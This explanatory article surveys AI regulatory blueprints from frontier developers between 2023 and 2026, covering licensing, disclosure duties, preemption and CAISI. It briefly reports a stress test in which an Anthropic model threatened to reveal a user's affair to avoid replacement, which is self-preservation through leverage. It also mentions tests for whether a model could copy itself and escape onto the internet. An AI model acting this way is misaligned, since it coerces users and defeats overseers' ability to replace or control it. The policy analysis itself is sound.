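# Regulatory blueprints and legislative proposals published by frontier AI developers

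## What company blueprints are and the terms they use

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own proposals for AI law in policy papers, draft legal frameworks, testimony and replies to government consultations. Most address the United States, where Congress had not passed a law on such models by early December 2026. The proposals agree on much but differ on some major points. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026) and Anthropic (*Advanced AI Framework*, 2026) both asked Congress to require safety testing of the strongest models. OpenAI wanted government testers to advise the company but let it decide whether to release a model, while Anthropic wanted the government to have some way to block or deter the release of a dangerous model.

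A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. A *blueprint* is a document in which such a company proposes law or policy for government to adopt. Unlike a blueprint, which concerns everybody's conduct, a *safety framework* covers only the company's own. It is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and decides whether to proceed. The two are harder to tell apart when a company proposes its own practice as law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, includes a disclosure scheme that Anthropic published in 2025 but leaves out the safety frameworks of Google and OpenAI, partly because Anthropic wrote its scheme as advice to legislators.

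### Kinds of document

No blueprint legally binds the company that published it. Some kinds are more precise than others, and the more precise a blueprint is, the more awkward it is for the company to back away from it later.

Policy papers leave the most room for interpretation. OpenAI describes its June recommendations on institutions as guiding principles and expects to work out the details with policymakers and technical experts. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, also from June, suggests that policymakers "consider" a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Either company could support quite different bills without contradicting its paper.

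A model legal framework is closer to a statute. Anthropic's has definitions, numerical thresholds and deadlines. Developers would report a serious safety incident within 15 days, publish a risk report at least every six months, and bring in an outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. A legislative aide could copy much of this into a bill, and an outsider can compare a bill with it to see what is missing. But Anthropic says it is more confident in some parts than in others, and it lists several options for blocking a release instead of choosing one.

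Chief executives also publish essays under their own names, and these tend to be blunter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, released *Policy on the AI Exponential* together with the framework. In it, he compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. The framework is more guarded and is probably better evidence of what Anthropic wanted Congress to enact.

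Executives who testify before a legislative committee answer questions that the company did not choose. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so testimony is somewhat reliable on matters of fact. It is a much less reliable guide to policy positions, which the company can revise a week later.

Companies also reply to government consultations. In the United States, these usually take the form of a *request for information*. A federal agency or White House office publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with questions and a deadline. Anyone may answer, and the agency often posts the answers online, but it does not have to respond to them or act on them. When an agency proposes a regulation, by contrast, it must address the significant comments before it finishes the rule. The White House issued a request for information in February 2025 while preparing its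 AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied in March. Such replies are useful for comparing companies because they address the same reader at the same time, but they are also lobbying documents, tailored to the administration that asked.

Endorsing a bill commits a company furthest, because the bill has a definite text and the company has to accept even the clauses it dislikes. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for four California bills. One of them, SB 813, would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for such assessments, but it backed the bill anyway. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four. The endorsement means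 somewhat less because all four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could help persuade the governor to sign them but could no longer shape their text. Lehane committed OpenAI to less on federal law, writing that it "expects" to support legislation that materially raises the safety bar, without naming a bill.

### The regulatory tools

A *coverage threshold* is the level of computing power, revenue, spending or capability above which a rule applies. Computing power is usually measured in *training FLOP*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which roughly indicates the model's scale. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS stands for operations per second.) Anthropic's threshold covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research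 and development. It would exclude a university laboratory that trained a model of that size but met neither financial condition, and a rich company that trained only smaller models.

*Licensing* means that a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a covered model. Microsoft proposed a version in 2023. Under that proposal, a new regulator would license models for deployment and data centers for training, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). A power to block is weaker than licensing because the developer may go ahead unless the government steps in.

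The difference between voluntary and mandatory schemes can be small in practice. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Yet the administration's scheme is nominally voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, described it as a "voluntary framework" that the administration reportedly completed in August 2026 and declined to make public.

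*Pre-release evaluation* means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. Testers might check, for example, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer, a government body, or an *independent assessor* can run the tests. An independent assessor is an outside body that tests models or audits a developer's compliance. A law can require testing without attaching any consequence to failure beyond publication of the result.

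An *audit* examines the company more than the model, checking whether the developer did what it committed to in its safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass an audit and still release something dangerous, which is one reason to want technical testing as well. OpenAI proposes both yearly audits of large developers and separate, periodic technical assessments of subjects such as security and progress toward *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI development that AI itself increasingly carries out. Pielemeier and colleagues report that auditors under Google's plan would at first look mainly at whether a company had followed its own stated process.

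A *disclosure duty* is a legal duty to publish safety plans, test results or incidents, but the developer doesn't need approval to proceed. The usual documents are the safety framework and the *system card*, a report published with a model that describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic would let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and would exempt incident reports to the government from public-records laws.

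Liability concerns who pays once harm has occurred. People can already sue under ordinary state law, so the argument in the blueprints is mostly about whether to keep those rights unchanged. A *liability shield* bars or limits lawsuits over specified harms. A *safe harbor* protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an approved audit. OpenAI opposes "blanket" safe harbors, which leaves room for narrower ones, while Anthropic writes that compliance with a federal regime should not in itself confer any safe harbor.

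*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It can be broad or narrow, and permanent or temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft with a time limit. Congress could displace strict state laws and put very little in their place, so Anthropic accepts preemption only if the federal law is rigorous.

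### CAISI, and why the states acted first

Many of the US proposals center on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small AI testing agency in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It has tested models before release under agreements with their developers. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it statutory powers and enough funding to do its work. This put the company slightly at odds with the White House. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the administration had just assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, while OpenAI preferred civilian scientists.

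In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, leaving neither a freeze nor a federal standard. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Trump administration wanted light regulation and that Republicans in Congress followed the president's lead. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and states continued to legislate. California and New York adopted frontier safety laws in 2025, and Illinois approved one in 2026.

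K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, treats AI regulation as following a familiar American pattern in which states act while Congress debates, and Congress later borrows from them. But it calls the federal outcome on privacy, its closest parallel, uncertain, so Congress may not take that last step on AI. OpenAI has made this pattern a strategy it calls *reverse federalism*, which means letting states converge on rules that Congress then adopts nationally.

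### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies to a Senate subcommittee in favor of licensing.
- May 2023: Microsoft publishes *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*.
- May 2024: Leading developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic send letters on SB 1047, a California safety bill.
- October 2024: Anthropic publishes *The Case for Targeted Regulation*.
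- January 2025: OpenAI publishes its *Economic Blueprint*.
- March 2025: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer the White House request for information on the AI Action Plan.
- June 2025: Amodei publishes an article against the proposed ten-year freeze on state laws.
- July 2025: Anthropic publishes its transparency framework for frontier models.
- September 2025: Anthropic endorses SB 53, California's frontier transparency bill.
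- June 2, 2026: OpenAI publishes *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.
- June 10, 2026: Anthropic releases its legislative proposal, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).
- June 25, 2026: Google announces its paper, in a post by Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.
- By mid-July 2026: Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has also published a plan, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.
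- September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- September 9, 2026: OpenAI endorses the four California bills.
- September 15, 2026: OpenAI confirms joint work on an industry standards body, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- By early November 2026: Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has published *The Future Is for Everyone*.
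- November 30, 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation.
- November 30, 2026: OpenAI proposes shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Four questions for every proposal

These documents differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions: what does each proposal require of its author and of the author's rivals, what power does it give government, and what does the author get in return?

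How a proposal would affect the company that wrote it depends on what the company already does. In a June 2025 article, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked for a national rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, risk-mitigation steps and release criteria. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* noted that Anthropic was already publishing such details. The rule would have meant little new work for Anthropic, but the company would no longer have been free to stop publishing this information.

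The same rule can affect rivals quite differently. A coverage threshold may exempt them, or it may cover them when they have no testing staff. Other proposals would put indirect pressure on rivals. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies bar frontier systems from government devices unless they have undergone a recognized safety evaluation, so a competitor that skipped testing would lose government customers.

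The proposed government powers range from receiving reports, through ordering tests and imposing fines, to halting a release. The procedures for using these powers matter about as much as the powers themselves. One of Anthropic's options would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. OpenAI would set a statutory deadline for CAISI's evaluations, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

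Some blueprints state what their author stands to gain, while others leave the reader to infer it. OpenAI openly asks for preemption of state laws on the same frontier risks and for legal certainty when developers cooperate on safety. Lehane adds a commercial reason, that widespread adoption of AI requires strong safeguards. A benefit to the author does not make a proposal bad policy. One national rule would probably spare OpenAI some compliance costs whatever the rule contained, so the relevant comparison is between that saving and how demanding the duties are that OpenAI accepts in exchange.

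## The case for licensing the most capable models

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both proposed that governments license the most capable AI models, which would have let a regulator stop the two companies from building or releasing their own products. Microsoft's support was not really independent, because the company had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had built the Iowa data center where OpenAI developed its GPT models.

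OpenAI and Microsoft proposed licensing the most capable models in four documents over four weeks. On May 16, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested licensing models above a capability threshold. On May 22, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) added an international inspectorate. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on May 25, gave the most detailed scheme of the four. On June 12, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) repeated the licensing proposal to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable.

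| Document | What would need permission or face control | Which body | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 16 | Developing and releasing models above a capability threshold | A new US agency | Loss of the license |
| OpenAI, May 22 | Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power | An international authority | Limits on deployment; no penalty specified |
| Microsoft, May 25 | Developing and deploying highly capable models; running the data centers they use | A new regulator | No penalty specified, but unlicensed developers would struggle to get computing power |
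| OpenAI, June 12 | Creating models likely to exceed those already shown to be safe; perhaps also supplying the computing power | None named | None named |

### What Altman told the Senate

Altman was fairly cautious in his written statement. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", together with incentives to comply. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because it only requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing. He also proposed that developers test their models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results, and that a broad group of experts keep the standards up to date.

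Altman went further in the oral exchanges, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licenses. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then check whether it met the standards. When Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build in the United States, Altman agreed with the comparison.

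He was less sure where to put the threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the computing power used in training was the easiest measure, though regulators would have to adjust the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define it by what a model could do. Pressed for examples, he suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, or help create new biological agents.

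Altman did not think that the models of 2023 needed licenses. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. The proposal would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, so it is weak evidence that the company was willing to sacrifice anything. It could still have been sincere, since someone who worried only about future models would have asked for the same thing.

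Licensing was also Altman's alternative to a pause. An open letter had recently called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman objected that nobody had said what would happen after the six months. He wanted developers to meet safety standards before training, however long that took.

### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, by which they meant AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The authority they proposed would inspect AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards.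 It could also limit how widely developers deployed their systems and set the level of security they had to maintain. It would find projects by tracking computing power and energy use.

OpenAI imagined that companies would first adopt some of the future rules voluntarily, individual countries would then impose them, and an international body would come last. At the hearing, Altman conceded that a global agency sounded impractical but argued that the United States had leverage through the supply of advanced chips.

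The IAEA is in some ways a poor precedent for the authority OpenAI proposed. It verifies and reports but cannot close a reactor, and licensing is left to national regulators. OpenAI's proposed authority would have had more power. Its job would also have been harder, because a reactor stays in one place, while Microsoft warned that moving model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) between countries is trivial.

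The founders limited the authority's remit to existential risk and left individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not face licenses or audits, which the founders called burdensome. They also suggested an agreement to limit how much frontier capabilities could grow each year. This would have gone well beyond licensing, because a developer might have had to wait even after passing every test.

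### Microsoft's layered scheme

Microsoft organized its proposal around the way companies build AI. It described a stack with data centers at the bottom, trained models in the middle and applications, such as chatbots, at the top. Applications mostly needed no new law, in its view. A bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, for instance, and using AI to make the decision is no defense. Models and data centers did need new rules, and a developer of a highly capable model would have gone through roughly these steps:

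1. The government decides which models count as highly capable. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold of computing power and replacing it soon with one based on capabilities, because more efficient algorithms would make computing power a worse and worse guide.
2. The developer notifies the regulator before a large training run and uses a licensed data center. It can rent one or qualify for a license to run its own.
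3. The developer looks for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, has internal and external experts test the model, and passes several checkpoints along the way.
4. The regulator licenses the model for permitted uses, with tighter controls where the remaining risk is higher.
5. After release, the developer and the data center keep monitoring the model and protecting it from attackers.

Microsoft was not entirely consistent about which stages would require a license. Its diagram shows one license for deploying models and another for training and deploying them in data centers, while its text also includes a license to develop a model. In either version, the regulator would have been involved well before release.

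The data-center license was mainly a means of enforcement. Data centers are much easier for a regulator to find than a small team of programmers. OpenAI's system in Iowa, for example, had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors and 285,000 processor cores. Operators of such sites would check that their customers held the right licenses and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft borrowed this idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

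AI systems that controlled critical infrastructure, such as power grids or water supplies, would also have had to run in licensed data centers, so that the operator could intervene if the system's own safety brakes failed.

Microsoft wanted these measures because it believed good behavior by the leading American developers was not enough. It said some developers would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate how hard it is to make safe. It admitted that even careful developers had sometimes learned the limits of a model's capabilities only after controlled releases to users.

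The scheme would have put obligations on Microsoft's own cloud business, and it explicitly allowed for rival clouds. But Microsoft also offered to help governments define the threshold and requirements for a license, so it would have helped set rules that applied to both itself and its competitors.

### OpenAI's moving threshold

In its June comment, OpenAI suggested that developers might need a license to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe", an idea that received less attention than the new agency. This threshold would rise over time. Once one company's model had proved safe, another company could presumably build an equally capable one without a license, so the requirement would mostly affect whichever company was in the lead.

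This would address much of the worry about protecting incumbents, but only if someone could establish that a model was safe. OpenAI did not say who would do so or how. It listed some possible conditions for a license, including risk assessments before deployment and state-of-the-art security, and thought that licensing suppliers of computing power could help with enforcement. It acknowledged that designing a licensing system involved "many open questions". The comment did not repeat the call for a new federal agency that OpenAI's chief executive had made a month earlier.

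### The researchers' case, for and against

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, is the most careful treatment of licensing. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper did not commit those companies, or even every author, to all of its claims. Its position is still close to OpenAI's. Both the paper and OpenAI's June comment list air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, in that order, as examples of licensed industries.

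The case for licensing rests on three difficulties with frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and testers may miss them. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and capabilities spread quickly. Meta, for example, gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites in violation of the terms. The strongest reason to require permission beforehand is that a regulator that acts only after a violation can fine the company but cannot recall the copies.

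A license to deploy would work somewhat like drug approval. The developer would have to show that the model met safety standards before selling access to it. The authors thought this might not be enough. Thieves could steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally or give them to paid testers first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models might never reach the public. The authors therefore also considered a license to develop, which could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before training. This too has precedents, since experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights in the United States, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

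The paper also sketched what might follow from a risk assessment. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions, and one with uncertain risks might need close monitoring for a period such as 12 months. If a model had both dangerous and safe uses, the developer would have to block the dangerous ones. If the developer could not adequately reduce a severe risk, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. The paper's example of such a model was an assistant that could design and order the manufacture of a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID.

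Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, and they warned that it could place an excessive burden on the systems of the time. Rules written too early might lock in poor practices and slow safety research, and companies might move abroad. A government could also abuse its power over AI for narrow political ends, a danger that the companies' own proposals hardly discussed.

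They also noted that the whole approach depends on frontier models staying expensive to build. In 2023, building one cost tens of millions of dollars, so a regulator would have had only a handful of developers to supervise. If millions of people could afford to build such models, licensing developers would make much less sense, and governments would do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defenses.

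### Objections and replies

#### It would entrench the incumbents

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, warned the senators that heavy requirements could keep out small companies without improving safety much. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they are supposed to regulate, and preferred to let injured people sue. Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies already controlled too much.

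Marcus nonetheless supported a new agency and wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had also called for licensing. So licensing was not simply a scheme that large companies invented to protect themselves, even if it might have had that effect.

Altman's main reply was that regulation should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and leave startups alone. This works for startups that stay well behind, but one that catches up would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Altman also pointed out that the cost of training already limited the frontier to a few companies, and that a small number would be easier to watch. That is probably true, but it is a reason to tolerate concentration, and licensing could still increase it. Anderljung and colleagues made more practical suggestions, including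 subsidies to help smaller developers comply and action against abuses of market power.

Applying for a license would probably be cheap compared with a training run. Delay could do more harm, especially to a company that needed to release its first large model before its money ran out. An incumbent can keep selling its old model while it waits.

#### It would harm open models

Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Microsoft's scheme appears to rule this out for the models it covers, because people would run them outside licensed data centers and nobody could monitor or withdraw them.

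Altman wanted to exempt open-source projects below the threshold, which does not help anyone who wants to release a more capable open model. Anderljung and colleagues valued open models, partly because they let academics study AI and hold companies to account, but thought that developers might have to keep the most dangerous capabilities closed for a while. They compared this to how security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it. But a software patch usually arrives within months, while defenses against an engineered pathogen might take years to build, and the regulator would have to decide when those defenses were good enough.

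#### Nobody had agreed on the tests

*Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI the week of the hearing, argued that Altman's proposal "isn't ready for prime time". One of his own examples, persuasion, illustrates the problem. Marcus told the senators about an unpublished study in which talking to opinionated language models changed users' views. If persuasion was the threshold, existing models might already have crossed it, although Altman said that they did not need licenses.

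Supporters largely accepted this criticism. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations, and they wanted governments to invest in standards immediately. Microsoft would have relied on computing power until a better measure was available. These are sensible replies, but a computing threshold only determines who must apply for a license. The regulator would still need a way to decide which applicants to reject. In 2023 Congress could have created an agency and funded it to develop tests, but it could not have confidently written a passing standard into law.

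#### The agency would lack expertise

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that the companies' scientists would easily outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing regulators, rather than a new agency, to enforce rules for particular uses, although she agreed with Booker that a specialized body might eventually be needed. A paper Google published that month also relied on existing regulators.

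Marcus replied that AI was moving too fast and raised too many different risks for scattered agencies to keep up, so one body should work on it full time. Anderljung and colleagues proposed waiting periods before regulators could take jobs in the industry, rotating staff between roles, and using independent experts. Microsoft's offer to share its own expertise would have made the agency more competent but also more dependent on the companies. Congress faced a similar problem, since most of the witnesses in its early AI hearings came from the technology industry, according to Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

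### How licensing faded from the companies' proposals

OpenAI supported licensing in June 2023, but by June 2026 it wanted to decide for itself whether to release a model. It is unclear when or why it changed its mind. Its tone had already changed by March 2024, when it told the NTIA, in a comment on open model weights, that progress relies on innovation and free-market competition (OpenAI, 2024). However, that view is compatible with licensing a few dangerous models, so the comment does not show that OpenAI had stopped supporting licensing by then.

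One possible explanation is that OpenAI only ever wanted licenses for future models and thought those had not yet arrived. That position would have been hard to maintain by 2026, because the company was then describing risks serious enough to need a federal testing law.

Microsoft kept its licensing proposal for at least some months. The Northlines reported that a version for India, published later in 2023, still advocated licensing powerful models. Microsoft's testimony to Congress, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, welcomed much of a legislative framework from Blumenthal and Hawley, and named safety brakes and "know your customer" duties among its priorities. When and why Microsoft stopped asking for licenses is unclear. Licensing was still being proposed in Congress in 2026, in the MONITOR Act.

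### Telling safety from protection

A licensing system could both make AI safer and protect incumbents, so evidence of one would not rule out the other. The most informative evidence would be how the regulator treated the largest companies. If it sometimes refused their models, or required safeguards they had not already planned, the license would be contributing to safety. If it approved everything they submitted, their models might be safe or the tests might be too easy. Independent testers could help determine which by checking approved models for dangerous capabilities that the official tests had missed.

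The fair way to judge how licensing treats newcomers is to compare models with similar test results. If a startup's model took much longer to approve than an equally risky one from OpenAI or Google, the system would be protecting incumbents, whatever its purpose. It would also be protecting them if it required things only a large company could afford, such as a large compliance department, without making the model any safer.

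Once experience showed that a given level of capability was safe, a regulator concerned with safety should raise the threshold so that other developers could reach that level without a license, as OpenAI's June comment implied. The leading companies' response would also be revealing, because if they opposed the change, they would be defending a rule that protected only themselves.

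## The case for requiring disclosure first

A licensing agency has to decide which models to reject, and in 2023 nobody had tests good enough for that. Under Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 proposals, which avoided this problem, developers would have to publish how they tested their models and decided whether to release them, but they would not need approval. Governments could then use the published evidence to decide whether they needed stricter rules.

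### Why technical standards would date

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. The company's own figures make this plausible. *The case for targeted regulation*, which it published in October 2024, reported that AI systems went from solving 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a software engineering test, to 49% a year later. On the hardest part of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, scores rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to the 81.2% that human experts achieved. If Congress had written either test into law in 2023, it would have needed to amend the law within about a year.

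Amodei's other reason came from the company's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework adopted in September 2023 that requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches a defined capability level. Amodei wrote in 2026 that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He gave no examples, and the 95% is probably a figure of speech. But a company can correct such a mistake in its own policy much more easily than Congress can in a statute.

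These are good reasons to keep particular tests out of a statute, but weaker reasons to require only disclosure, because a law can require a developer's precautions to be reasonable without naming any test. Anthropic itself had suggested something like this.

### From October 2024 to July 2025

In August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. Two months later, the company set out the kind of regulation it would prefer and urged governments to act within eighteen months.

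Anthropic wanted developers to publish policies like its RSP, along with risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and wanted some way to verify what they published. But it warned that "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices", so it argued that regulation should give them a reason to do better. A regulator could list the threats that every safety framework had to address, set standards for the frameworks, or compare them and put pressure on the companies with the worst ones. Anthropic did not choose among these options, and asked mainly that the rules be simple and flexible.

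Amodei responded to the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws in a June 2025 article in The New York Times. He called the freeze "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported, and asked for a national transparency standard instead. Under his proposal, states could pass narrow disclosure laws in the meantime, which the national standard would later supersede. Other critics of the freeze included 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

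To show why disclosure mattered, Amodei described a stress test in which Anthropic's latest model threatened to reveal its user's affair after learning that he planned to replace it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the test "very contrived" in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. That may be fair, but the two men could debate the test only because Anthropic had chosen to publish it.

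Anthropic followed with its transparency framework on July 7, 2025. By then it had dropped its request for incentives to write better safety frameworks, and it proposed no outside verification. Axios (2025) described mandatory transparency as a light-touch approach, at a time when the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules. Amodei wrote a year later that such measures were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". It is therefore unclear how far Anthropic thought disclosure was the right policy for 2025 and how far it was asking for what it thought it could get.

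### What the 2025 framework required

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is two pages long and would apply only to the largest developers. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm caused by models acting on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. It leaves out cyberattacks by people using AI, although Anthropic had discussed them at length the previous October.

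Each company would have to write and follow a *secure development framework*, Anthropic's name at the time for a safety framework. The framework would identify the models it applied to, explain how the company tested for catastrophic risks and reduced them, name a responsible corporate officer, and describe how the company could change the framework. The company would post it on a public website and keep old versions for at least five years. Anthropic set no minimum level of safety. Its reference to "unreasonable" risks might let a government lawyer argue that a company's framework was too lax, but the specific requirements are mostly about what the framework has to describe.

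When a company released a new model, or added a substantial new capability to an existing one, it would publish a system card summarizing its tests, their results and the safeguards its safety framework called for. It would also certify that it had complied with the framework. No outsider would check the certification. Its legal force would come from a ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance.

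Anthropic relied on the same ban to protect whistleblowers. It reasoned that once lying about compliance was illegal, existing whistleblower laws would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Companies would also have to describe their internal complaint procedures and protections against retaliation. An employee who thought the company's plan was dangerously weak would get little protection if the company was following it, since there would be no violation to report. In December 2025, Anthropic strengthened the proposal to make it illegal to punish employees for raising concerns about violations.

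An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though Anthropic did not say how large they should be. A company would have 30 days to correct a violation. This is sensible when a company has forgotten to post a document, but less so when it has released a dangerous model without the promised safeguards, because people could do a lot of harm with the model in that time.

The framework did not require companies to report safety incidents, which Amodei later described as part of the transparency approach.

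### A dangerous capability found before release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model when its testers discover that it can guide someone with basic training through making a deadly pathogen. The developer has already promised, in a safety framework on its website, to apply strict filters and better protection against theft to any model with this capability.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would not have to tell anyone, even the government, about the discovery at this point. The system card is due only at release, so if the developer shelved the model or used it only inside the company, the public might never learn of the discovery.

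If the developer did release the model, the system card would have to summarize the tests, their results and the safeguards. The developer could leave out the name of the pathogen, the test questions and any details that would help people get around its filters. It could also withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information. It would have to identify each omission and briefly justify it, but nobody outside the company could check the justification.

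If the filters are not ready by the planned release date, the developer could wait. It could also release the model anyway and falsely certify that it had followed its framework, which could lead to penalties. Or it could amend the framework to remove the promise of filters, then release the model with a truthful certificate. This last option appears to be legal under the proposal, as long as the developer follows its own amendment procedure and posts the new version. Critics would probably notice, and the embarrassment might stop a company that cares about its reputation.

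Under the proposal, no official could make the developer delay the release, hire outside testers, hand over its full results or withdraw the model later. If the testers had found that the model was extremely good at helping people break into computer networks, the developer apparently would not even have had to publish that finding, because such attacks were not among the listed risks.

### Turning existing practice into law

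Leading developers already did most of what Anthropic proposed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not yet published one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

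The quality of the disclosures varied much more. Among the seven companies compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risks for Claude 4 Opus, while DeepSeek reported none for R1. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company covered by Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic did not lead on every measure. Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports on their models for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), but the index's staff had to prepare Anthropic's.

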